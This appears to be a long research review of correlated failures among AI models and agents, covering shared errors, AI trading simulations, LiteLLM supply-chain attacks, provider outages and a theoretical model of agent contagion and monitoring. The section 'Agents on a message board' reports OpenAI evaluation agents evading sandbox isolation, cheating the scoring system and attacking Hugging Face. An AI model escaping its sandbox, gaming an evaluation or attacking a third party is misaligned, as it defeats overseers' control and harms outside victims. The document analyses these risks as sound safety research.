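*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right on more than 99% of questions.

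A high correlation can also result from the way researchers define an error. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. Spiro defined the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so every model's error includes the same outcome. Two forecasters who guessed at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would have errors correlated at 0.86 if half the events happened. The 0.77 is hard to interpret without the same calculation for human forecasters on the same questions.

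Spiro also tested whether the models' biases had spread to people on the forecasting site Metaculus after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Forecasts on 179 questions moved toward the models' predictions, but no more than would be expected from people learning what was going to happen. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, so it does not rule one out.

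### When many employers use similar models

Researchers worried about shared algorithms before language models became common. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that two employers can each gain by adopting the same, more accurate hiring algorithm, yet together make worse hires than if both had kept their own judgment. The blog post *Algorithmic Monoculture* by elmerdata reviews this work and a 2026 study of about 4.2 million real job applications screened with one vendor's tests. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for rejection every time. If the decisions had been independent, that rate would have fallen below 0.1% by the tenth application, but with the vendor's models it would have taken 25 applications. None of 939 sampled applicants failed all 495 models that could have assessed them, so even one vendor's models differed enough to give each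 of them some chance.

Kim and colleagues simulated a similar market with language models. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and assumed that each employer would interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers picked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the difference is harmful.

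Monoculture also had a benefit in the simulation. When each employer could hire only one person, applicants who found work got jobs they ranked higher if all employers used the same model. The favored applicants received many offers and could choose among them. The number of people hired depended on the number of jobs, so shared errors mainly changed who was hired. In a lending market, by contrast, a shared error can increase the total loss.

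### What a second checker adds

Two checkers fail together if both accept the same false statement. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance of this in terms of each checker's error rate, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors, ρ:

chance that both accept it = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first part is what independent errors would produce, and the rest comes from correlation. For two equally accurate checkers:

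| Each checker's error rate | Correlation | Both miss the error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% |

A correlation of 0.36 makes the second checker much less useful than it seems, but lowering the correlation to 0.26 would help less than halving both error rates would.

Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. They trained simple classifiers to read from a model's internal activity whether it represented a statement as true. Errors correlated at 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But mixing families only slightly reduced the share of false statements that both classifiers in a pair accepted, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, mixing families raised this share from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5%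 to 29%, so which models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

The researchers also developed a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave each model pairs of opposite statements, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both statements, they share at least one error. The check misses cases where both models accept only the false statement, because their answers are then consistent. It can therefore detect fewer shared errors in more consistent models even when they make just as many.

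### Why adding more models stops helping

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to a crowd of AI traders. They split each trade into two parts. One responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and pushes the price toward that value. The other, the residual, includes everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend or a news story. Unrelated residuals cancel out across many traders, but if residuals are correlated, some of their pressure on the price remains.

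Let *s* be the variance of one model's residual, a measure of how widely it varies, and *r* the average correlation between two models' residuals. The average residual of *N* models then has a variance of:

Var = (1 − *r*)*s* ÷ *N* + *rs*

One can think of each residual as the sum of a part that all the models share, with variance *rs*, and a part of its own, with variance (1 − *r*)*s*. Averaging shrinks the models' own parts but leaves the shared part unchanged. Ross and colleagues estimated *s* at 0.021 and the shared part at 0.010, which implies that *r* is about 0.48:

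| Number of models | Variance with these estimates | Variance if models were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.00002 |

Ten models are clearly better than one, but adding another 990 makes almost no difference. However many models there are, they vary about as much as two independent models would, since 0.021 ÷ 0.010 is 2.1.

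The formula is standard statistics and applies equally to human traders, so only the estimate of *r* is evidence about language models in particular. Ross and colleagues estimated it from the responses of seven models to 64 invented market situations, which differed in the gap between price and value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers subtracted only each model's response to the price gap, so if two models both bought after a favorable analyst's report, that counted toward *r* even if buying was sensible. They also averaged five answers from each model in each situation, which removed some random variation and so raised the correlation. The estimate of 0.48 measures how similarly the models behaved, and only some of that similarity may be shared error. The study included no human traders, so it cannot show whether people would behave less alike.

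Other studies have found similar limits when answers are either right or wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judging the same items provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

Ross and colleagues did not test whether the limit holds as the number of traders grows, but Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran a close equivalent in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. In their simulated betting markets, copies of one small model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Ten copies counted as about 1.4 independent forecasters. Going from 5 copies to 40 barely changed that number, and the market's accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%, no better than one copy working alone.

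Begin and colleagues also found a possible cause in a common training step, which teaches a model to produce the kind of answer that people, or another model, prefer. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation between copies' errors from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. It also raised the larger model's accuracy from 68% to 78%, so skipping it would leave that model less accurate. The questions came from a collection built around common misconceptions, which probably makes shared errors more frequent than in everyday use. The researchers tested only fairly small open models.

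### Does it help to use different providers?

In the panel run by Ross and colleagues, pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated residuals. Capability scores from two general benchmarks, neither about finance, explained roughly half of the differences in correlation between pairs. Sharing a provider had no statistically significant effect. The researchers conclude that using more providers does not address the main cause of correlated failures.

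The result for capability is plausible because Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in far more models, but the panel alone is weak evidence. Its 21 pairs come from only seven models, and each model appears in six of them. One unusual model, such as a very small one that answers erratically, could lower six correlations and create much of the pattern. Statistical tests that treat the 21 pairs as independent observations overstate the certainty.

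The evidence on providers is even weaker. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, although seven models would form 21 pairs. If one of the eight was left out, only three pairs shared a provider, so an effect would have had to be very large to show up.

Kim and colleagues compared more than 60,000 pairs of models on Hugging Face and almost 2,500 on Helm, and on both they found more agreement between models from the same company. The company effect was not statistically significant in their résumé task, which had only 20 models. The most likely explanation for the conflict with Ross and colleagues is that a shared provider makes errors somewhat more alike, but their study tested too few models to detect it. How much a shared company matters also varies between tests. On Helm, high accuracy had about six times the effect of a shared company, while on Hugging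 Face a shared company had a slightly larger effect than high accuracy.

Newer results are also mixed. Gorbett and colleagues found that errors were less correlated across model families than within them, but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference. In that study, 15 small models gave rough numerical estimates, and their errors on the same questions correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 after limiting the effect of extreme values. Removing questions with suspect answers in the answer key changed the models' shared errors by only about 5%, so mistakes in the key were not the main cause. Begin and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. Mixing models therefore helps, but ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones.

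Using several providers is still a sensible defense against an outage or a compromised model at one of them, even if it does little about mistakes that all of them make. Kohli simulated AI savings managers, using a correlation taken from Ross and colleagues, and found that spreading clients over many providers greatly reduced the damage from a fault at one of them. False news that reached every provider's agents still pushed share prices down by about 1.2%, whether clients were concentrated on one provider or spread over ten.

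### Markets with sound and false information

Ross and colleagues also ran simulated markets in which language models and noise traders, which buy and sell at random, traded one asset for 100 rounds. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 about a third of the way through and fell to 90 after another third. The language models saw the price and an imprecise estimate of the true value. The price rose when buying exceeded selling.

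Replacing noise traders with models brought the price closer to the true value, and each increase in the models' share brought it closer still. This happened with all three models tested, each in its own market. The models that traded most aggressively on a gap between price and value did best. Correlated trading helped here because the shared information was sound, so the models all pushed the price in the right direction.

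The researchers then added eight pieces of commentary to what every model read in every round, all claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high and telling the models to trade on a lower figure. Suppose the true value rises to 120 while the price is still 100. A trader who believes the estimate buys, but one who reduces it by 25–30% gets a value of 84–90 and sells. In markets made up entirely of models, the average pricing error reached five to seven times that of a market with only noise traders. When the commentary was neutral, every trade the models made moved the price toward the true value. With the false commentary, only 42–68% did, depending on the model.

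This is good evidence that AI traders can do more harm than random ones when they all act on the same false information, but much weaker evidence that capable models are dangerous because they think alike. The commentary told the models how to trade, so the experiment partly measured whether they followed instructions. Human traders who trusted the same commentary might have sold too. Each market contained only one type of model, so the experiment could not test whether a mixture would have done better. The most capable of the three models made the largest share of trades in the wrong direction, as the paper's argument would predict, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The researchers ran each setting only five times with sound information and three times with the commentary.

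The false commentary was a common shock, like the frozen LUNA price that cost the lending protocol Venus millions of dollars in 2022. Independent sources of information would have helped in both cases.

A market can also crash without false information if many agents follow the same selling rule. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured how three commercial models decided when to sell, then built simulated markets around those decisions. They started with a fall like the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Adding 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell deepened the crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. In the formula for a liquidation cascade, total fall = *d* ÷ (1 − *g*), this increase would correspond to a *g* of about 0.47, compared with the 0.1–0.2 that Garcia Seuma measured on Hyperliquid. But the result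 depends on how much the 400 agents trade relative to the rest of the simulated market, which the researchers chose.

Kohli found much weaker feedback. Even under harsh assumptions, with all agents using automatic risk limits and managing up to 20% of the market, the equivalent of *g* reached only 0.06. The simulated agents trade in daily steps and follow fixed rules, so the simulation cannot capture a crash that lasts minutes or an unexpected decision by a language model.

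Kohli also replayed past crises with AI savings managers added. If they had managed 10% of the market in 2020, share prices would have fallen almost nine percentage points more than the 40% they actually lost. The AI managers did not deepen the slower declines of 2008 and 2022, because they sold early and started buying again before prices hit bottom. Similarly, Aave's automatic selling did little lasting damage until prices fell unusually fast.

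### Do models follow the crowd?

Models can act alike because they react the same way to the same news, or because they copy one another. Economists often reserve "herding" for copying, in which traders ignore what they know and follow the market. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) found that language models herded less than people did.

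Hansen and Lee repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals had traded an asset worth either 0 or 100, but replaced the people with four language models. Each trader could see earlier trades and received a private signal that was right 70% of the time. In the simplest version, a trader should always follow the signal, because the price already reflects everything that earlier trades revealed. In another version, the price adjusts too slowly, so following the crowd is sometimes profitable.

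Hansen and Lee (2026), in an updated version of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, report these results:

| | People | Language models | Models told how to maximize profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the crowd, simplest version | 4.9% | 0% | not reported |
| Followed the crowd, slow prices | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Traded on the private signal, slow prices | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |

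The models avoided herding largely because they ignored useful information. In one round, the price was 62 and most earlier traders had bought. One model ignored those trades and reasoned that the asset was worth 70 on average after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it would have sold after a bad signal. Taking the trades into account raised those values to 96 and 83, so buying was right after either signal. When Hansen and Lee gave the models extra guidance on maximizing profit, the models followed the crowd in almost half of their decisions. A bank would probably give its trading agents similar guidance, so the figure of zero is a poor forecast of their behavior.

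The experiment is consistent with the findings on correlated errors. When prices were slow to adjust, three of the four models always followed their private signals. Their trades differed only because the researchers gave them different signals. If they had all read the same news story, they could have made the same trade without copying one another. Hansen and Lee state that they did not study model monoculture.

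The models also relied on human associations. They traded almost perfectly when green meant good news and red meant bad, but when the researchers swapped the colors, a quarter of their decisions went against the signal, whether it was red or green. The swapped colors might confuse people too, but an error like this could affect every copy of a model on the same day.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in a larger experiment without money. They gave 168,480 agents, built on 13 models, the titles of 48 new songs. Each agent chose four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Only some agents saw how many recommendations each song had already received.

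Agents that saw the counts mostly chose songs that had become popular early. When songs were listed in random order, seeing the counts shifted the agents' choices about nine times as much as it had shifted people's in a well-known 2006 music experiment. When the most popular songs were listed first, it shifted them about four times as much. People also tended to correct early mistakes. In 15 of 16 human groups, later choices moved closer to those people made without seeing the counts, while the models showed no consistent improvement.

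The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to the songs and chose which to download, whereas the models read lyrics. All the agents in a group also used the same model. But the effect of showing the counts is well established, because it appeared with all 13 models, and the researchers ran eight separate groups of 720 agents for each model and each way of listing the songs.

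More capable models followed the crowd less in this experiment, although Ross and colleagues found that more capable models behaved more alike. These findings can both hold if more capable models rely less on others' choices and more on their own judgment, but their judgments are more similar. Better models could then copy each other less while making shared errors harder to avoid.

The tasks probably explain some of the difference between the trading and music experiments. Hansen and Lee gave the models a signal with a stated accuracy, which made it easy to calculate a value and ignore everyone else. A song has no correct rating, so its popularity may seem a reasonable guide. Real investing involves both kinds of judgment. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) notes that nobody has tested which behavior dominates in live markets, and that none of the studies it reviewed applied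 existing herding measures to AI agents trading in those markets.

Models may also follow experts instead of one another. In *Fin-Bias* (2026), many models agreed with a financial analyst's rating more than 90% of the time when the rating appeared in the report they read. But commercial models agreed with the analysts about 85–90% of the time without seeing the rating, so most of the agreement did not come from copying the rating. If thousands of agents read the same few analysts, an analyst's mistake could still reach all of them at once.

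Experiments on price bubbles disagree too. In *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), language models traded an asset with a known value in a setup that often produces bubbles among people. The models mostly kept the price close to that value, but they varied less in strategy than human traders. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that prices rose above the asset's value in the early rounds and then fell back, much as they do with people. This happened both in markets with one type of model and in markets that mixed several.

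## Shared software and shared models in deployed AI agents: the incidents of 2026

AI agents can fail together even if their models make different mistakes, because they also share software libraries, login systems and data centers. In 2026, shared parts like these failed several times outside the laboratory. Separately, that July, hundreds of OpenAI agents influenced one another during a test and attacked a real company.

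### Malware in a shared library

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public registry for Python code. LiteLLM is a free software library that lets an application use AI models from many providers. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts its installations at about 15–20 million a week.

The malware searched computers for passwords and access keys, including keys to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and sent them to the attackers, according to The Hacker News (2026). A company that uses LiteLLM to depend less on any one AI provider may keep the keys for all its providers on one machine.

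The attackers got into LiteLLM through Trivy, a program that checks code for security flaws. *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026), a reconstruction by the security firm CloudSEK, dates the first theft of credentials from Trivy to 27 February. Trivy's developers canceled the credentials they knew about but missed at least one, and on 19 March the attackers released malicious versions of the scanner. LiteLLM had not set its release system to use a specific version of Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the scanner could also read the passwords for publishing new releases. Nobody has published records showing exactly when the attackers took a password, but LiteLLM and PyPI both describe this route.

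Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes. FutureSearch, a company that reported the malware, says 46 minutes in its analysis *LiteLLM Hack* and counts 46,996 downloads in that time. PyPI says 2 hours 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. It also says the first user report arrived 79 minutes after the upload, but by the other accounts the files were already blocked by then. PyPI ran the block, so it should know best when it took effect. The longer period would also explain its higher download count.

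Neither count measures the number of victims, since one company's automated systems can download the same file many times. In the first malicious version, the malware ran only if a program loaded a particular part of LiteLLM. In the second, it ran whenever Python started, even for an unrelated program.

### Who installed it, and what contained it

Exposure depended mostly on how an application specified the version it needed. An application that requires exactly version 1.80.0 gets the same code every time, but one that requires "1.80 or later" normally gets the newest release, which on 24 March was malicious. FutureSearch found 2,337 other packages on PyPI that required LiteLLM, and 88% of them had version requirements that allowed a malicious version.

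Many people could have installed LiteLLM without choosing it. According to CloudSEK, it reached one machine through a plugin for the code editor Cursor. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the program with its components fixed at known versions, was safe. DeFi's composability creates a similar problem, since users can come to depend on software they didn't choose.

A bug in the attackers' second version made it keep starting new copies of itself until the computer crashed, which was hard to miss and helped expose the attackers. Without the bug, the theft could have gone on for longer.

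Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to help train AI models, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Meta then stopped working with Mercor, according to *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database. CloudSEK later linked about 434,000 files captured by the attackers to more than 2,500 organizations. The Hacker News points out that this figure reflects possible exposure across the wider campaign and is not a count of victims.

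The malicious releases were a common shock to everyone who installed them, whichever AI model they used. The spread from Trivy to LiteLLM to Mercor was contagion, because each break-in made the next possible. The Trivy break-in also gave attackers access to a European Commission cloud account, from which they took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data.

PyPI's block stopped new installations but did not disable the stolen keys, which each affected organization had to replace itself. LiteLLM replaced its credentials, paused releases and published a clean version on 30 March. On 2 July the FBI warned that the attackers were likely to keep using old keys.

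PyPI now advises programmers to wait, for example three days, before installing any new release. That wait would have kept out both malicious versions. But it delays security fixes too, so some update tools exempt them. The advice also depends on somebody examining new releases early, because if every user waited, security researchers would have to find malware without a crashed computer to alert them.

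PyPI can also block a package automatically when enough trusted users report it. It did this for telnyx, another library that the same attackers compromised, but the malware was still available for 3 hours 42 minutes. Nearly half of that time passed before anyone reported it.

### A second compromise in October

On 21 October 2026, another attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. It quickly removed the file but forgot to cancel the key.

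The attacker used the key on 10 October and found that the tool stored a login with full control of LiteLLM's code repositories. The agents needed a login only to propose code changes, but the company had given them its owner's login. The attacker then used that login to steal logins from two engineers.

LiteLLM normally required each new release to be approved from an account tied to a physical device in its office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used one stolen login to start the malicious release and another to approve it. Wang notes that someone with the owner's login could have switched off the stricter rule anyway, though this would have been easier to notice.

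| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the attackers got in | A malicious security scanner | A leaked key that LiteLLM had not canceled |
| Time until PyPI blocked the release | 40 minutes to 2 hours 32 minutes | About 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Downloads from PyPI | 47,000 to 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| LiteLLM's official container images | Safe | Some malicious |

After March, LiteLLM replaced its permanent publishing passwords with short-lived ones. This protects against someone who has stolen only a password, but the attacker in October controlled the release process.

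Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use such logins to run AI services at the victim's expense. As of 26 October, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach from this release.

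### Outages at AI providers

Provider outages are also common shocks, and they can happen without an attacker. On 25 July 2026, errors affected ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and the API that connects other companies' applications to its models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026), this was OpenAI's fourth service incident in four days, and the company had 900 million weekly users.

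In a write-up that appears to describe this outage, OpenAI blames a single configuration update that was incompatible with an internal service handling logins and other essential functions. Users had problems in two periods, the second lasting about 34 minutes. A company that used ChatGPT as a backup for an agent built on OpenAI's models would have lost both the agent and its backup.

Using a different provider would have solved that problem, but it might not have helped on 3 September, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. Claude and Grok began to fail within minutes of each other, shortly after 9:25 a.m. New York time, and ChatGPT followed at 10:43. All three had recovered by 1:07 p.m. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' incident records and found that the three outages overlapped for 93 minutes. Tauschek,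 in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, reports that outside monitoring also detected a shorter period of failures at Google's Gemini, although Google's public status page listed no incident.

OpenAI blamed its outage on a routing error, and Anthropic blamed infrastructure problems. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said that its Memphis computing center had failed and apologized to its "impacted compute partners". The apology suggests that the failure affected other companies, but SpaceXAI did not name them. If Anthropic was one of them, Claude and Grok may have failed for the same reason, though none of the providers has linked the outages.

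Coincidence is also possible, because outages have become common. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* counts days in the first quarter of 2026 when user complaints about a service exceeded ten times its usual level. Claude had 39 such days and ChatGPT had two. If they had fallen at random over the 90 days, the expected overlap would be:

39 × 2 ÷ 90 = 0.87 days

It is therefore unremarkable for both services to have problems on the same day. Three services failing within the same 93 minutes is harder to explain by chance, but the public evidence does not show that the failures had a common cause. Claude's count may partly reflect its rapid growth, since more users file more complaints.

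Backup providers still help in an ordinary outage if a company has set up the switch in advance. Ticong recommends testing the switch by temporarily removing the main model and checking that employees can finish the same task.

An agent that stops working usually does less harm than one that acts on false information, unless its job depends on acting in time. When most of MakerDAO's bidding bots stopped in March 2020, the remaining ones bought borrowers' ether for almost nothing. A company that relied on an AI agent to stop fraudulent payments could face similar losses during an outage.

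### Agents on a message board

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI ran them in separate sandboxes that should have kept them apart, but they found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from the AI evaluation organization METR, as summarized in UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*.

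Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior (beSpacific, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They concentrated on 7–13 July. Greenblatt (2026), under the same title, writes that the agents took less than four hours to find a way to cheat that worked across the whole evaluation. They then worked together for days on getting the scoring system to accept it.

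The incident is closest to herding, since hundreds of similar agents adopted the same strategy. It also involved contagion, because the board let one agent's discovery spread to the rest. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of discovering a particular way to cheat:

chance that at least one discovers it = 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

Testing one agent at a time would find the cheating in only one run in a thousand. At that rate, an average of about one agent in the group of 1,200 would know how to cheat if the agents couldn't communicate, but with a shared board there is a 70% chance that all of them could learn it. Single-agent tests would therefore greatly underestimate what the group might do.

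The investigation shows that the agents influenced one another, but not how many would have cheated on their own. The laboratory studies found that similar models often make the same mistakes without communicating, and all these agents had the same reason to look for a higher score. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to run the same evaluation on similar agents that cannot exchange messages.

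Even with the board, about 500 of the agents did not join the attack. At least one of them refused after recognizing another agent's activity as malicious. It is unclear how many of the others refused rather than simply never taking part.

An evaluation of hacking skills is also an unusual setting, and most commercial agents have less reason to attack another company. The failure of the sandboxes is more widely relevant. Anyone can look up the links between DeFi contracts, but OpenAI had intended these agents to have no links, so a map of their permitted connections would not have shown the board. In Perrow's terms, this made the system more complex than an ordinary liquidation cascade. But it was also more loosely coupled. The agents worked together for days, so people had far more time to intervene than in most DeFi failures.

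### Unsupported stories of AI-caused crashes

According to two stories, AI trading agents caused crashes in early 2026. One story involves 15,000 agents and $400 million, and the other a $500 million flash crash. Neither has a known primary source, so they are not evidence that AI agents have crashed a real market.

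## From contracts to AI agents: a theoretical model and the limits of the comparison

No crash caused by AI agents has been documented, so economists have to use theory to study how one might happen. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model a large group of agents built on the same foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that developers adapt for many products. Both work at the Federal Reserve, but their preliminary monograph presents only their own views.

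Three of their results are relevant to the DeFi cases. First, when agents share a model, extreme losses have a floor that adding more agents does not lower. Second, contagion has a threshold. Third, monitoring cannot prevent harm that is irreversible once an agent acts. The mathematics is mostly standard, so the main question is whether its assumptions fit real agents.

### A floor under extreme losses

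Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about 10 fail each day, and even the worst 1% of days average only about 19 failures. Now suppose all 1,000 depend on one model with a flaw that makes every agent fail on 1% of days and none fail on the rest. Both cases average 10 failures a day, so the average can't be used to tell them apart.

Adding agents smooths out independent failures but does nothing about the shared flaw:

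| Number of agents | Share failing on the worst 1% of days, if independent | Share failing on the worst 1% of days, with one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 1.3% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 1.1% | 100% |

Nagaraj and Lee's model includes both kinds of failure. Each agent has losses of its own, averaging μ, and a shared shock with probability *p* costs every agent a further *M*. They measure the danger by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. If *w* is the share of cases that count as the worst, and the shock is no more common than that, then the expected shortfall per agent in a very large group is:

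floor = μ + *M* × *p* ÷ *w*

In one of their examples, μ is 0.15, *M* is 1, *p* is 3% and *w* is 5%, which gives a floor of 0.75 even though the average loss is only 0.18. The same reasoning applies to bank loans, since a recession hurts many borrowers at once, however many loans a bank makes. Ross and colleagues' formula for AI traders has a similar floor.

Using more models reduces the number of failures on the worst days if the models' flaws are unrelated. With 250 agents on each of four such models, the worst 1% of days would average about 265 failures, instead of 1,000 with a single model, but at least one group would fail on about 3.9% of days instead of 1%. The benefit is smaller with real models, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. A company can also limit the damage from a bad update by giving it to a few agents first.

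A larger group may be a more attractive target. Suppose an attack costs $1 million to develop and earns $100 from each agent it compromises. It would lose money against 1,000 agents but bring in $10 million from 100,000. When size attracts attacks in this way, Nagaraj and Lee find that the floor rises as the group grows. The attackers who put malware into LiteLLM also benefited from scale, since one upload could reach every company that installed the new version.

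Agents that don't share a model might also fail together if they influence one another. Let λ be the share of the other agents' average harm that each agent adds to its own. The average harm is then multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − λ), which has the same form as the formula for a liquidation cascade. A constant λ only magnifies harm that has another source. Suppose instead that agents defer to one another more in a crisis, so that λ rises from 0.1 to 0.6 in 3% of cases. The average harm in the worst 5% of cases is then 0.29, compared with 0.17 overall.

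Splitting the agents into 16 separate groups would remove about four-fifths of that gap, but only if crises hit each group independently. No experiment has tested whether agents defer more under stress, so Nagaraj and Lee call the idea a conjecture.

### When a fault spreads

Suppose each agent is in contact with 8 others on average and has a 20% chance of passing a fault on to each. One faulty agent then causes an average of 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 new cases, those cause about 2.6 more, and the fault spreads. If the chance is 10%, each case causes only 0.8 new ones, and the outbreak dies out after an average of five cases in all. The threshold between these outcomes is a 12.5% chance, at which each case causes an average of one new case.

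Above the threshold, an outbreak slows as it runs out of agents to reach. Let β be the number of new cases that each case causes at the start. In a large group with random links, the share of agents that a large outbreak reaches, *S*, satisfies:

*S* = 1 − e^(−β*S*)

| Chance of passing on the fault | New cases each (β) | Share of agents reached |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | close to zero |
| 12.5% | 1.0 | close to zero |
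| 15% | 1.2 | 31% |
| 20% | 1.6 | 64% |
| 25% | 2.0 | 80% |

*S* is also the chance that a single faulty agent starts a large outbreak. At β = 1.6, the fault would therefore die out early about 36% of the time. Anyone who saw only those cases might wrongly conclude that the system was safe.

Dividing the agents into four isolated groups would limit an outbreak with one starting point to 16% of all agents. An attacker who started an outbreak in every group could still reach 64%. Companies may also spend too little on isolation, because each pays the full cost of isolating its own agents while others share the benefit.

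Random links are a convenient assumption, but real networks often have hubs, such as a tool that nearly every agent uses. Hubs can let a fault spread even when the average agent has few contacts. Nagaraj and Lee expect other kinds of networks to have a threshold too, but at a different level.

The model also includes a second route, in which one agent persuades another to do something harmful by making the request look legitimate. If each case leads to 0.8 new cases through technical links and 0.4 through persuasion, the total is 1.2, enough for a large outbreak. A security team that checked only the technical links would miss the danger. But this result assumes that a persuaded agent can pass on the fault by both routes. If it can only persuade others, the outcome depends on the larger of the two numbers, 0.8, and the outbreak dies out. In July 2026, OpenAI agents used a message board to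 spread a way to cheat. This shows that agents can influence one another in this way, but not how often persuasion works.

### Harm that no one can undo

When harm builds up gradually, monitoring is a race. It succeeds if:

time to detect the fault + time to react < time until the damage is done

Suppose a monitor checks an agent every 10 minutes and raises an alarm after three suspicious readings in a row. The monitor takes 25 minutes on average to detect a fault. If staff need another 20 minutes to respond, they can stop a fault that takes two hours to do damage, but not one that takes 15 minutes. Checking every five minutes would halve the average detection time. Adding monitors that all miss the same faults would not help detect those faults.

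Venus responded too late in May 2022, pausing almost six hours after the LUNA price froze. The inequality also provides a measure of tight coupling, because a system is tightly coupled in practice when damage occurs before anyone can respond.

Some acts are final at once, such as sending an irrevocable payment or deleting the only copy of a database. Let Λ be the average number of such mistakes a year. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the chance of at least one mistake in *T* years is:

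1 − e^(−Λ*T*)

If such a mistake happens once in 20 years on average, the chance of at least one is 4.9% in one year and 39% in ten. The formula has no term for the number of monitors or their speed, so only a lower Λ reduces these chances. A company could stop some agents from making irrevocable payments. If that halved Λ, the ten-year chance would fall to 22%. Trading firms do something similar when their systems reject any order above a fixed size before it reaches the exchange.

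The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions that the harmful act takes no time and that a monitor's actions don't change how often such acts occur. The second assumption is doubtful. OpenAI's agents worked together for days in July 2026, and noticing this early and switching them off would have prevented whatever they did later. Monitoring can therefore reduce irreversible harm when there are warning signs.

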